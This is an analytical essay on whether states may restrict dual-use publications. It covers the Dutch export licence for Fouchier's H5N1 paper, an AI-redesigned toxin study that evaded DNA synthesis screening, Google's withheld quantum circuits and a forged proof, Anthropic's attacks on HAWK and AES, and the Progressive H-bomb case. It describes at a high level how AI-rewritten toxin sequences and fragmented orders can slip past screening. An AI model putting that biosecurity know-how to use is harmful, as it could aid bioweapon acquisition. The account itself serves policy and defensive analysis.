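The Dutch government, unlike the US health department, had the legal power to treat Ron Fouchier's manuscript as an export of sensitive technology. This made it a crime to send the manuscript from Rotterdam to *Science* in Washington without a licence. According to Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, no European government had required an export permit for a manuscript before. Fouchier got his licence and published the paper in full, but his employer, Erasmus Medical Center (Erasmus MC), fought until 2015 to establish that he had never needed one.

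### How a manuscript became an export

Governments first designed export controls on biology for germs and equipment. The Australia Group, a set of states that coordinate their controls, keeps lists of dangerous pathogens and of equipment such as fermenters and spraying systems. In 2002 its members decided to control the transfer of knowledge as well. In 2004 UN Security Council Resolution 1540 required every state to maintain effective export controls against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The European Union set out its rules in Council Regulation 428/2009, which applied in all member states.

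Annex I of the regulation listed the items that people could export only with permission from their national government. They included highly pathogenic bird flu viruses of subtype H5, such as H5N1, and a separate entry covered the related technology. "Technology" meant specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a listed item, and "export" included emailing such information outside the EU. A paper explaining how to produce an H5N1 virus that spreads through the air therefore contained controlled technology, and emailing it to an American editor was an export that needed permission.

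Many scientists found this reading strange. The virologist Andrew Pekosz, quoted in CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, thought export licences were for tangible things that appear clearly on a list. The regulation also expressly covered information sent by email, but he was right that applying it to a journal article was a big departure.

Two exemptions protected science, and Charatsis gives their definitions in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*. "Basic scientific research" was work done principally to gain new knowledge of fundamental principles or observable facts, and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". Information was "in the public domain" if someone had made it available without restricting its further spread.

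The public-domain exemption covers only information already released, so it does not protect a new result before publication. A scientist with a new result has to argue either that the research was basic or that the result adds nothing to what others have published. The American exemption for "fundamental research" avoids part of this problem because, as Charatsis explains, it covers applied as well as basic research.

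### From the demand to the licence

The government first used its licensing power for the World Health Organization's meeting in Geneva in February 2012. Henk Bleker, the junior minister responsible for export licences, described the conditions to members of parliament on 8 March, according to *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), a record from the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house. Fouchier could share the details with nineteen people, each identified by name and position, and had to take the documents back at the end. A Dutch official supervised the meeting.

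Six members of the government had written to the Tweede Kamer the day before the debate to announce that sending detailed information about the virus abroad required a licence. Bleker would weigh the benefits to health and science against the risks to security. They did not regard the Geneva meeting's advice to publish as final, because no specialist in security or weapons proliferation had attended. Fouchier had sent *Science* the first version of his paper long before the letter.

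In the debate, Bleker took a broad view of what counted as an export. He said that publishing in *Science* sent the information outside the EU, and that for the time being he would also treat publication in a Dutch or other European journal as an export, because such a journal also had readers outside Europe. He conceded that this was debatable and had discussed it with his German and British counterparts. Ormel, a Christian Democrat, observed that on this view a scientist would need a licence to publish in the *Barneveldse Krant*, a Dutch local newspaper. He also asked whether Fouchier had already broken the law by presenting results at an international conference. Bleker answered that this was possible but that he could not judge it.

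According to WGBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012), Dutch and US export rules also prevented scientists from freely sharing information with colleagues overseas while the papers were on hold. When the US advisory board met in late March to reconsider its advice, both governments had to issue special licences before foreign experts at the meeting could read the new versions. The experts read the papers in hard copy and handed the copies back.

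In *H5N1 Researcher to Defy Dutch Gov't?*, Scudellari reported that Fouchier had told *Nature*, after the board voted for publication, that he was prepared to defy the export controls. A ministry spokeswoman said the maximum penalty for a deliberate or severely negligent breach was six years in prison or a fine of €78,000.

On 19 April a Socialist member of parliament, Van Gerven, accused the government of scientific censorship and proposed a motion to lift its "publication ban". Bleker replied that there was no such ban. The Tweede Kamer's *VAO vogelgrieponderzoek Erasmus MC* (2012) records his argument that the law only forbade export without a licence, that nobody had decided to refuse one, and that it was up to the scientist to apply. The distinction mattered less than he implied, because Fouchier could not lawfully send the paper to *Science* without a licence, and on Bleker's own view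 he could not give it to a European journal either. Such a licence requirement is a prior restraint, even when officials expect to grant the licence.

Thirty experts then met in private at the foreign ministry in The Hague on 23 April. They included Fouchier, Kawaoka, representatives of both journals and officials from Indonesia and Vietnam, where some of the virus material came from. The organisers wanted to hear the arguments and did not ask for a recommendation, as Bleker later told the Tweede Kamer. Fouchier applied for a licence under protest on 24 April and received it without conditions on 27 April.

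Bleker (2012) announced the decision in *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*. His letter mentions only two considerations: the US board's advice in favour of publication and the US government's acceptance of it. A press statement the same day added that he had weighed all the benefits and risks, with particular attention to health, safety and the freedom to research and publish. Enemark finds it unclear how the government reached its decision. It had insisted on assessing the security risk itself but never explained what it found.

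### The Haarlem judgment

Erasmus MC objected to the licence requirement even though Fouchier now had his licence. The government rejected the objection in December 2012, and the case went to the District Court of Noord-Holland in Haarlem. Both sides agreed that H5N1 was on the list and that the regulation controlled technology relating to it, but they disagreed about the exemptions.

Fouchier's side argued that the research was basic because the team wanted to understand the genetic principles that govern airborne spread and had no particular application in mind. It also argued that the work was in the public domain because the team had only used public knowledge in a systematic way. Scientists had published the techniques for modifying flu viruses from 2000 onwards, and others had identified the mutations in the viruses behind earlier pandemics.

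The government replied that even if the overall aim was fundamental, the individual experiments had practical objectives. One manuscript showed which mutations make the virus spread through the air, and a companion paper showed which of them already occurred in nature and which strains were closest to having the full set. Known methods could still lead to new results, and the government believed these results could help someone produce a weapon.

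On 20 September 2013 the court ruled for the government on both exemptions. It read them narrowly because the regulation's main purpose was to prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It held that the research was not basic because adapting a flu virus to spread between mammals was a practical goal. Researchers could not decide that question for themselves, it said, because this would undermine the state's duties under Resolution 1540. The public-domain exemption failed because the team's steps and choices had produced entirely new results. The court took *Science*'s willingness to publish them as further evidence that they were new.

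The court's conclusion on the public domain is convincing. A method can be new even when every step in it is already known, and Enemark points out that gathering scattered information into one clear account takes time and skill, which saves readers from doing that work themselves. But the court went too far in treating the journal's interest in the paper as evidence of novelty. Journals mostly print new findings, so by that reasoning almost any paper worth publishing would lose the exemption.

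The ruling on basic research is weaker. Nearly every laboratory experiment has an immediate practical goal, such as growing a culture or producing a mutant. If having such a goal disqualifies an experiment, very little experimental biology is basic, although under the definition only the work's *primary* aim matters. Charatsis traces the definition to the Frascati Manual, the OECD's handbook on research statistics. The manual includes a category called "oriented basic research", which scientists do in the expectation that it will help solve practical problems later. Fouchier's work fits that description quite well, though Charatsis does not decide the point and doubts that the distinction between basic and applied research is much use in export control.

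Fouchier's inconsistent descriptions of his work did not help his case. Koos van der Bruggen, who helped develop the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity, was interviewed for Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*. He recalled that Fouchier called the work fundamental in the licensing dispute but elsewhere described it as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines. The inconsistency was hard to avoid, because Fouchier's best argument for publishing the paper was its practical value to public health, and that value made it harder to claim the exemption for fundamental research.

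The judges accepted that a licence requirement could harm science to some extent, through delay or restricted access to the most sensitive findings, but they gave higher priority to monitoring activities that might spread weapons. Erasmus MC had also warned of unequal treatment, since no other EU state would demand a licence in such a case. The court dismissed this concern as hypothetical, but it had some basis, because Bleker had told parliament the year before that opinions differed on when publication was an export.

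Neither Charatsis nor Enemark reports a ruling on freedom of expression. In their accounts, the court weighed the interests of science against those of non-proliferation, and the regulation's purpose decided the outcome. A court applying Article 10 of the European Convention would instead have had to ask whether this particular paper posed a threat that justified a restraint, and whether a milder measure would have dealt with it.

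### The virologists' objections

The judgment alarmed virologists well beyond Rotterdam, and in October 2013 the European Society for Virology (2013) wrote to José Manuel Barroso, the president of the European Commission. The society warned that every manuscript on the roughly 90 human, animal and plant pathogens listed in Annex I might now need a permit before it could appear in an international journal. It cited an estimate that Dutch scientists alone published about 100 such papers a year. Easy applications reportedly took about eight weeks, which is a long time during an outbreak, and the officials reading them might know little about scientific publishing.

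These figures probably overstate the burden. They cover papers that deal with listed pathogens, but the regulation controlled only information necessary to develop, produce or use them, which a study of how many chickens fell ill in an outbreak would not normally contain. Bleker himself had called it an illusion to think that export rules could stop every scientific publication. Still, a cautious university had good reason to ask for a licence whenever it was in doubt, because the court had read the exemptions narrowly.

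The society also doubted that the controls would stop anyone. It argued that a terrorist group with the necessary facilities could use data already in the public domain to make a more powerful weapon, such as smallpox. Controlling one paper would therefore not remove the danger of biological terrorism, but the paper could still have added to that danger. The society did not oppose oversight in principle. It suggested a European advisory board like the American one and offered its members' expertise to judges.

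The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences made a similar proposal, recommending a permanent committee that researchers could consult about possible misuse of their work. The government rejected the idea in October 2014, saying its export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. The Academy regretted the decision. Van der Bruggen pointed out that both offices belonged to the government and that dual use involves more than exports.

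### The appeal, which left the question open

The Court of Appeal in Amsterdam issued its ruling on 15 July 2015. It held that an appeal makes sense only if winning could improve the appellant's position. Fouchier had received an unconditional licence and had lost nothing except legal fees, and a wish for clarity in future cases was not enough. The government should therefore not have considered the original objection, and the Haarlem court should not have heard the case. The Court of Appeal rejected the appeal but also annulled the 2013 judgment. It did not decide whether the research was basic or whether the regulation applied to it.

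The Dutch government nevertheless regarded its approach as vindicated. Van der Bruggen thought the common opinion was that researchers still had to ask for a licence under the same rules, although the only judgment supporting this no longer had any force. Charatsis takes the ruling to confirm that a licence requirement is not necessarily a prohibition. That is true, but under human rights law, having to get permission before publishing is itself a restriction, even when the state gives permission.

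The ruling also makes the licence requirement hard to challenge. A scientist who is granted a licence has no case. One who is refused can sue, but cannot publish the paper while the courts decide, which took three years in Fouchier's case. Van der Bruggen understood the ruling to let a scientist who does not want to apply bring a challenge before applying. Publishing without a licence and challenging the requirement afterwards would risk prosecution. Officials will probably grant most applications, so the courts may rarely rule on what the exemptions mean.

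### Who has to prove what

Human rights law requires the state to justify a restriction, but in the Haarlem case export law put most of that burden on the researchers. Once a pathogen was on the list, the government could require a licence for a paper about it without showing that the paper was dangerous. To avoid needing a licence, the researchers had to show that an exemption applied, and the court read the exemptions narrowly. Some scientists would go further. Enemark quotes the microbiologist Michael Imperiale, who argued that when the risks are uncertain, those who want to publish should have to show convincingly that the risks are insignificant.

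A list is useful because officials cannot assess a paper's risks before they know it exists. Requiring a licence so that they can read the paper is easier to defend than refusing a licence. The burden of proof should shift to the government when it refuses, because by then it has read the paper and can say what the danger is.

British law requires a justification earlier, when ministers make the order that imposes export controls. Under section 8 of the Export Control Act 2002, an order may not restrict the communication of information "in the ordinary course of scientific research", or the act of making information generally available to the public, unless the interference is necessary and goes no further than necessary. This test is close to the one in human rights law, and the section protects applied as well as basic research. But the minister decides what is necessary, judging by the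 circumstances when the order is made, and the section does not govern individual licensing decisions. The section also could not override the EU regulation, which applied directly in Britain while the country was a member.

The EU replaced its regulation in 2021 with Regulation 2021/821. In the preamble, it recognises that universities have particular difficulties with export controls because they are committed to the free exchange of ideas, and it calls for guidance suited to them. But it kept both exemptions and their definitions in the new annex, and did not add a necessity test like the British one. Another government could therefore make the argument that succeeded in Haarlem, and a researcher could dispute it on the same grounds.

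### The tests applied

The licence requirement was a restriction because it was a legal duty backed by a criminal penalty. The Netherlands is a party to both UN covenants and the European Convention.

Legality is the hardest question to decide. The classification of H5N1 was not in doubt, although *COVID-19, SARS-CoV-2, and Export Controls* (Millett and Rutten, 2020) argues that the way export lists classify viruses creates unnecessary ambiguity. The regulation was public and covered information sent abroad by email. A virologist who took legal advice could have foreseen that it might apply to a manuscript sent to Washington, and the European Court of Human Rights accepted in both *Spycatcher* and *Hertel* that a general law may apply to a new kind of case. However, no government had used the regulation this way, and the definition of basic research gave little guidance. In September 2012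 the Dutch government admitted to the Tweede Kamer that it had no policy or detailed rules for dual-use research at any stage, including publication. The licence requirement narrowly passes the legality test for the paper sent to *Science*, but it would probably have failed for a European journal or a conference talk, where the responsible minister could not say with confidence what the law required.

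The aim was legitimate. The government wanted to keep others from using the information to make a biological weapon, which was the regulation's purpose. Article 19 lists both national security and public health as grounds for restricting expression.

The evidence on necessity was mixed. The justice minister, Ivo Opstelten, told parliament in March 2012 that there was no concrete sign of a terrorist threat to the Netherlands, and that a terrorist group was unlikely to be able to make such a weapon with the knowledge then available. Little can be inferred from this about what the paper would add to that knowledge. The US board had at first unanimously opposed publishing the details, and a third of its voting members still objected to Fouchier's revised paper at the end of March. This division among experts over a specific paper gave the government enough reason for a short review of its own.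 Until April it could rely on the researchers' voluntary restraint, but Fouchier's threat to publish without a licence suggests that a request to hold off would no longer have been enough. The review therefore meets the necessity test. The public record is not enough to judge whether refusing the licence would also have been necessary, because the government never published its assessment of the risk.

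The burden on Fouchier was proportionate. Four weeks passed between the board's vote and the licence, and he applied only in the last week. His paper appeared seven weeks after Kawaoka's, but the licence accounts for only part of that gap, and he did not have to remove anything from the text. Enemark complains that the regulation offered a government only full publication or censorship, and proposes a permit to send findings to a named list of scientists. Dutch officials could apparently already do something like this, at least for a meeting, since they had granted a licence in February for nineteen people in Geneva. Such a permit would have been milder than a refusal, but not milder than a three-day wait followed by full publication. The licence requirement would be disproportionate if it applied routinely to every paper on a listed pathogen and delayed even easy cases by eight weeks.

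## AI and code-breaking papers published with parts held back or delayed

The plan to share the missing H5N1 details with vetted scientists failed because nobody could set up a system in time. In October 2025 *Science* published an AI study with such a system in place. In 2026, Google announced that it had a better method of breaking encryption but kept it secret, while Anthropic warned the people affected by its own code-breaking results and then published them in full. These researchers decided for themselves what to hold back, so this was not a restriction in the legal sense. Their experience still helps in judging what a government could lawfully order, because it gives some idea of how long secrecy lasts and how well milder measures work.

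### How redesigned toxins passed DNA screening

A biologist who wants to test a protein usually orders the gene for it from a company that manufactures DNA. Because someone could order the gene for a poison, these companies screen orders with software, most of which checks for similarity to known dangerous sequences. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and what it does depends largely on the shape the chain folds into. Quite different sequences can fold into much the same shape, so a toxin rewritten in a new sequence might still be poisonous without resembling any sequence the software checks for.

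In October 2023, while preparing a case study for a workshop, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann tested whether toxins redesigned with AI could get past DNA screening. They used freely available AI design tools to create thousands of variants of the poison ricin. Two large DNA manufacturers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, then checked the variants with their screening software. Ticong (2025) reports in *'Up to 100%' of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* that up to 100 per cent got through. Jacob Beal, whose team makes one of the screening programs, told MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2025), that 10,000 variants of a toxin had passed through his easily.

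The researchers extended their work, the Paraphrase Project, to 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and ten from viruses. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* puts the number of variants at roughly 76,000. Nobody made any of them in a laboratory. The team used software to predict each variant's shape, compared it with the original, and paid most attention to the variants that seemed most likely to work. Before any fixes, results differed widely between screening programs, and some flagged hardly any of these variants. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a December 2024 preprint by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports that the programs caught 97 per cent of them on average after the fixes.

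In a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann recalled that it took only a week or two to get the main screening programs to detect rewritten ricin. Extending the fix to other proteins took longer, and the team worked in confidence with companies, biosecurity organisations and officials for ten months. In July 2024 it told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that now has more than 40 members in ten countries, about the flaw and where to get the updated software. The White House science office had known for some time. One of its officials called the flaw the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, a computer security term for a weakness that defenders do not yet know about. Nothing in the team's account suggests that the government ordered anyone to keep quiet.

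It is less clear how dangerous the flaw was. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, welcomed the study but told the US broadcaster NPR that without laboratory work nobody knew whether the redesigned toxins would act like the originals (*AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, 2025). Making the toxins to test them might break the treaties against biological weapons. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the method on harmless proteins in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*. Their results suggest that the design tools may not be good enough to produce a protein that both works and escapes the updated screening.

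James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at Twist and worked on the study, told NPR that his company had referred fewer than five orders to the police in ten years. He thought the number of people seriously trying to misuse the technology might be close to zero. The low number of referrals is somewhat reassuring, but it includes only orders that Twist found suspicious, and the study was about orders that look innocent.

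### The vetted access scheme

The team spent far longer deciding what to publish than fixing the software. Wittmann estimated that the decision took between a year and a half and nearly two years. Some of the experts they consulted wanted full publication so that people could build better defences, while others thought such information should never be made public. The preprint left out many details. When the team submitted the paper to *Science*, the peer reviewers asked for some of the missing details, and the published version, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), restored many of them.

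The most sensitive material went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva. Tessa Alexanian, its technical lead and one of the paper's authors, said on the Microsoft Research podcast that the team sorted the material by how much each item would help someone who meant harm, compared with running the open-source tools from scratch. The redesigned sequences alone might help a little. The sequences together with a record of which ones had escaped screening would help "quite a bit". The third category was the complete code, which would save an attacker the work of assembling the tools.

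Applicants give their name, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides. Alexanian said that most people with a recognisable institution, or a good explanation for not having one, should be able to meet the requirements. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons and invites a reply. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty not to disclose the material. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the scheme provides for declassification once the risks subside and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently.

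These arrangements settle most of the questions that made the H5N1 plan fail, such as who would vet applicants and run the system. The job was also easier because the team had nearly two years, a rich company paid, and no health ministry needed the data to look for an outbreak. US freedom-of-information law, which had made it risky for the American government to hold the missing H5N1 pages, does not apply to a private body in Geneva. Export law remains a difficulty. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) describes an unnamed organisation that had data much like the Paraphrase material and expected to pay lawyers to deal with export controls and to spend staff time on every applicant.

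The scheme has two weaknesses that would matter more if a government had imposed it. Alexanian's employer controls access to data from a paper she co-wrote, so the people deciding who may check the work are not fully independent of it. Microsoft also gives no date or test for declassification. An obvious test would be whether current screening programs catch the variants, since the list would then be of little use to an attacker.

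The team later tested whether the fixes would catch an attacker who ordered a gene in short pieces and joined them later. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) cut 5,505 dangerous sequences into about 700,000 fragments and ran them through four updated programs. Two programs reliably recognised fragments as short as 50 DNA letters without further changes, and newer versions of the other two did better than before. The researchers expect this kind of screening to fail if AI tools learn to design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones, which current tools mostly cannot do. They deposited the new data with IBBIS as well.

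Withholding the data probably reduces the threat a little. Anyone can run the design tools, but without the screening software it is hard to learn which variants evade it. The benefit should shrink as screening programs improve and attackers get better tools.

### Google's secret circuits

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects much of the world's internet traffic and most cryptocurrencies. A quantum computer could in principle break it with Shor's algorithm, a method from the 1990s, but nobody has built one large enough. Researchers publish estimates of the size needed so that companies know how soon to switch to newer encryption. Around mid-2025, Craig Gidney of Google found a way to do the attack's central step, adding two points on the curve, with about a tenth of the resources previously needed.

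Gidney recounts in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that he had published similar improvements before, but this time met resistance. He thinks it is possible but unlikely, with a chance between 10 and 50 per cent, that a machine able to use his method will exist within years. If that happened, some companies, especially hardware makers, might not have replaced their encryption in time, and a published method could help attackers more than defenders. As a compromise, in March 2026 Google and its academic partners published the computing resources the attack would need and a zero-knowledge proof that they had the method, but not the method itself.

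A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. Here the secret was a circuit, a list of operations for a quantum computer. Google wrote an ordinary program that takes a circuit, tries it on 9,024 random inputs, stops if any answer is wrong, and counts the resources used. Other software then produced a short certificate showing that the program had run on a circuit and the circuit had passed. Anyone could check the certificate without seeing the circuit. One of Google's two circuits needed 1,175 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer's memory. The other needed 1,425 but used fewer of the most resource-intensive operations. From these figures the team concluded that an early quantum computer could break a key in as little as nine minutes.

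The secret lasted about two months. At the start of June, André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria in Rennes, posted a preprint with circuits that needed similar resources to Google's and were slightly better on one measure. He had worked them out from the Google team's earlier papers. Four months before the announcement, the team had explained a more compact way to multiply numbers on a quantum computer, for a different purpose. Multiplication uses more resources than any other part of adding points on the curve. Gidney had expected someone to make the connection within the year.

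Gidney now thinks the team should have published openly, and that secrecy would have failed even without the earlier paper. He argues that announcing a secret solution draws people to the problem. Quantum computing is such a small field that the number of people working on the problem could easily grow a hundredfold. Knowing that a solution exists also makes it easier to find. He adds that the researchers could be in danger, because once they prove that only they know how to do something valuable, criminals and governments know whom to threaten.

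Much of this depends on Google having announced the result. If the team had said nothing, it would have attracted no competitors, and Schrottenloher might not have started looking. But silence would have left companies with an outdated estimate of how long they had to replace their encryption. It is hard to warn people how few resources an attack now needs without also telling rivals what they should be able to achieve.

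Gidney also observes that keeping one result secret can require keeping related results secret. To keep the circuits secret for long, Google would also have had to hold back its multiplication technique, which was useful for unrelated work and looked harmless when it came out. A government trying to keep such a method secret would face the same problem on a larger scale, because it would need to restrict related research whose relevance nobody had yet seen. It also could not order a researcher in Rennes to stop without France's help.

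### The forged proof

Two weeks after Google's announcement, the security company Trail of Bits published a certificate that Google's software accepted. It was for a circuit that seemed to beat both of Google's, with 1,164 qubits, about half as many operations in total, and none of the most resource-intensive kind. The company explained in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (Trail of Bits, 2026) that no such circuit could work on a quantum computer.

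Keegan Ryan, who forged it, had found two flaws in Google's checking program. The program did not check that each instruction in the secret circuit was valid, so he could write instructions that did the work of a resource-intensive operation without adding to the count. It also let an operation use the same qubit as both input and output, so he could erase information at will, which ordinary computers do all the time but quantum circuits must avoid. With both tricks he could claim any number of resource-intensive operations, including a believable one.

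Google fixed the program, and the flaws do not affect its scientific claims. Schrottenloher's independent result makes it very unlikely that Google was bluffing. But for the first two weeks, nobody outside the team could have told a genuine breakthrough from a forgery by checking the certificate alone. Trail of Bits warns that a forged proof could spread fear of a breakthrough that never happened. Readers of a zero-knowledge proof cannot examine the method as they could in an ordinary paper, so they have to trust the software that checks the proof. Ryan could find the flaws only because Google had published that software with good instructions.

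A zero-knowledge proof can show the public that a result is true while the method stays hidden, but other scientists can neither correct the hidden work nor build on it. This weakens the argument a government might make that such a proof is a fair compromise. Trail of Bits recommends the usual practice for software bugs, which is to publish the technical details about 30 days after a fix becomes available. But the fix for elliptic-curve cryptography is to replace it everywhere, which will take years.

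### Anthropic's results on HAWK and AES

Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had made available only to selected users, to find attacks on two algorithms. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) stresses that neither attack endangers any system now in use.

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message. Its designers meant it to resist attacks by quantum computers and entered it in a competition run by the US standards agency, NIST, where it had withstood two years of expert review. Mythos Preview found a hidden symmetry in its mathematics that makes keys much easier to recover. Recovering a key for the smallest version now takes 2<sup>38</sup> steps instead of 2<sup>64</sup>, about 67 million times fewer. Larger versions are still impractical to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as large to regain its intended security,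 which would remove much of its appeal.

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is the most widely used cipher of its kind. The version that Anthropic studied scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers often attack shortened versions to gauge the full version's safety margin. Mythos Preview found an attack on seven rounds that is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. To use it, an attacker would first have to get the victim to encrypt 2<sup>105</sup> messages of the attacker's choosing, which is impossible in practice.

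Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June 2026 and gave advance copies of its findings to the US government and companies. On 28 July it published both papers in full and, at the same time, notified NIST's public mailing list. It included working code for the HAWK attack and a record of the model's reasoning at the key moment of the AES work. The delay also gave Anthropic time to check the results. Two of its researchers needed nearly a month to be confident that the AES attack was correct.

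There was little reason to hold back more. NIST publishes candidate schemes so that outsiders can break them before anyone relies on them, and hiding the flaw in HAWK could have led to its adoption. Others might soon have found the attack anyway. Finding it took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, and the person directing the model was not an expert in that branch of cryptography. Anyone with a comparable model and that much money could have tried it, and more people gain access to such models over time.

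Anthropic leaves open the harder question of what researchers should do if a model breaks a cipher that people actually use. With software bugs, the usual practice is to tell the people who can fix the problem, wait, and then publish. But replacing a cipher takes far longer than fixing a program, and another model might find the same weakness long before the replacement was finished. A short delay would still help, because the operators of the most important systems could start switching first. A government would have trouble justifying a delay that lasted until everyone had switched. Criminals might have the method by then, and the ban would mostly keep it from people who wanted to know whether they were safe.

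### What journals can and cannot stop

Journals already hold back some papers without government orders. On 30 September 2025, two days before *Science* published the toxin study, the WHO brought together editors, major publishers and a preprint publisher to compare practices. WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* describes journals asking authors to declare possible dangers, sending worrying papers to expert reviewers and passing difficult cases to senior staff. The participants complained that definitions of dual-use research differ and that AI makes the risks harder to assess. They wanted more consistent assessments and better handling of sensitive data and code.

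A publisher has much more freedom than a state to restrict research. Under its policy, *Dual Use Research of Concern*, Springer declines a paper containing hazardous information unless the benefits of publishing it outweigh the risks, and it may remove a paper it has already published. Unlike a state, Springer does not have to show a direct and immediate connection between the paper and a threat, and an author who disagrees can go to another publisher.

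That freedom to publish elsewhere limits what journals can achieve. The WHO meeting identified alternative publication routes as a weak point, and the cases here support that. The toxin study's main findings appeared as a preprint ten months before *Science* printed them, Schrottenloher's circuits also appeared as a preprint, and Anthropic announced its results on its own website. A government order addressed only to journals would not have stopped any of these releases. An order covering every way of putting a paper online would be a far broader prior restraint, and courts would examine it more strictly.

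Some biosecurity researchers are trying to arrange delays among themselves. In *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*, Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi describe a consortium, founded in 2024, that coordinates the response when someone finds a flaw in DNA screening. The most studied flaws tend to affect many screening programs, so telling one company is not enough. Voluntary coordination like this makes it harder for a government to claim that only an order would work.

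### Whom vetting shuts out

The usual objection to vetted access is that it favours scientists who already have advantages. Carter and Butchello, who interviewed people running such schemes in biology, agree that relying on common signs of legitimacy disadvantages newer and poorer organisations, particularly in the Global South. A professor at Stanford can easily supply a university email address and a list of publications, which are harder to provide for someone at a new laboratory in Lagos who may have just as good a reason to request access. Some scientists also hesitate to give their names because they fear their research interests could cost them funding or expose them to intimidation. If an American government laboratory ran the scheme, some foreign researchers might find it difficult to take part.

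The objection matters legally when a state runs the scheme or requires it. The ICESCR forbids discrimination in the right to science on grounds that include national or social origin and property. Excluding every applicant from one country would be very hard to defend, because nationality is poor evidence of what an individual intends. If a government has specific intelligence about a particular institute, it would have to base its decision on that evidence and allow a challenge.

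IBBIS has partly answered the objection by accepting explanations from people without an institution and giving reasons when it refuses. Whether that is enough depends on who gets access, which would be easier to judge if IBBIS published its acceptances and refusals by country. One of the people Carter and Butchello interviewed thought a person should judge what applicants submit, rather than leaving it to automatic checks alone. Another participant in their project wanted access to be free or cheap for all legitimate users.

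Carter and Butchello recommend letting people use a tool over the internet without downloading it, because the host can then watch for misuse and give more people access. Something similar might work for the Paraphrase data. A developer in any country could submit a screening program, and IBBIS could run it on the withheld sequences and send back a score. Many applicants would then not need to see the sequences. Some vetting would still be necessary, because a scientist who wanted to check the original study would need the sequences themselves.

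### Could a state have ordered the same?

No government invoked a law in any of these cases, so legality cannot be judged. An American official would have needed a statute allowing the government to delay or edit a private paper, and a request like the one in the H5N1 case would not have been enough. Export law might cover some of the toxin data, since most of the 62 listed toxins are subject to export controls or similar concerns, but it is uncertain whether a heavily rewritten toxin still counts as the listed one. A restriction would have had a legitimate aim in every case, because preventing poisonings protects public health and keeping thieves out of bank accounts protects the rights of others.

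An order to keep the toxin study confidential while companies repaired their software would have been necessary and proportionate. The team could name the flaw, demonstrate it on real screening programs and say what would end the danger. Ten months is a long time for a prior restraint, but extending the fix beyond ricin took that long. Once companies had installed the updated software, a government could not have justified continuing to suppress the main findings. The authors chose to spend further months debating what to print, but a state could not have imposed that delay merely because its experts disagreed.

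Of the material now with IBBIS, the record of which variants escaped screening, and probably the complete code, would pass the necessity test, because each gives an attacker something that would otherwise take a lot of work to get. It is doubtful that the bare sequences would pass, because Alexanian herself says only that they might help, and a state has to show more than that. Vetted access would be a proportionate way to protect the more dangerous tiers, provided the state added a fixed review date and an appeal to someone independent of the authors.

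An order to keep Google's circuits secret would have failed the necessity test. No existing machine could use them, their designer thought one was unlikely for years to come, and the secret lasted two months without protecting anybody. The order would also have been disproportionate, because making it effective would have meant restricting ordinary research on quantum arithmetic. A government could have asked for a few weeks to warn the makers of vulnerable hardware, but Google could have done that without an order.

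Anthropic's HAWK paper posed no threat, so even a two-month delay would have failed the necessity test. An order would also have been disproportionate, because telling the designers was enough. The AES paper is a closer case. A government might reasonably want a few weeks to find out whether the new technique could be extended to the full cipher, and a delay that short would have been proportionate because Anthropic needed the time to check its own work anyway. The US government has not said what it concluded from its advance copy, so there is no way to judge whether a delay was necessary.

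## The hydrogen bomb article and proposals to classify AI research

The disputes over bird flu, toxins and encryption each concerned a few papers, but a legislature can make a whole field secret, as the US Congress did with nuclear weapons in 1946. Someone who works out how a nuclear weapon functions may commit a crime by publishing it, even if they have never seen a government document. Some writers on AI policy think Congress could treat dangerous AI research the same way. Only one American court has ruled directly on whether the nuclear law can stop a publisher, in a 1979 case about a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb.

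### The injunction against The Progressive

Howard Morland, a freelance writer, worked out how a hydrogen bomb works by interviewing scientists and Energy Department employees and reading public sources. He explained it in "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It", an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. On 27 February 1979 the managing editor sent the article to the Energy Department and asked officials to check its technical accuracy. They answered that a significant part of it was secret by law and offered to help rewrite that part. The magazine said it would publish anyway, and the government sued on 8 March.

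The judge's opinion, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), sets out both sides' arguments. The government conceded that some of the information was already public, but said it was dangerous to explain certain concepts together for the first time. The physicist Hans Bethe supported the government with a sworn statement that the public literature did not reveal the design. The magazine replied that any diligent reader could find the material, that other countries had it or could get it, and that the government was relying on conjecture in peacetime. Its editor wanted to show that secrecy did not make the country safe.

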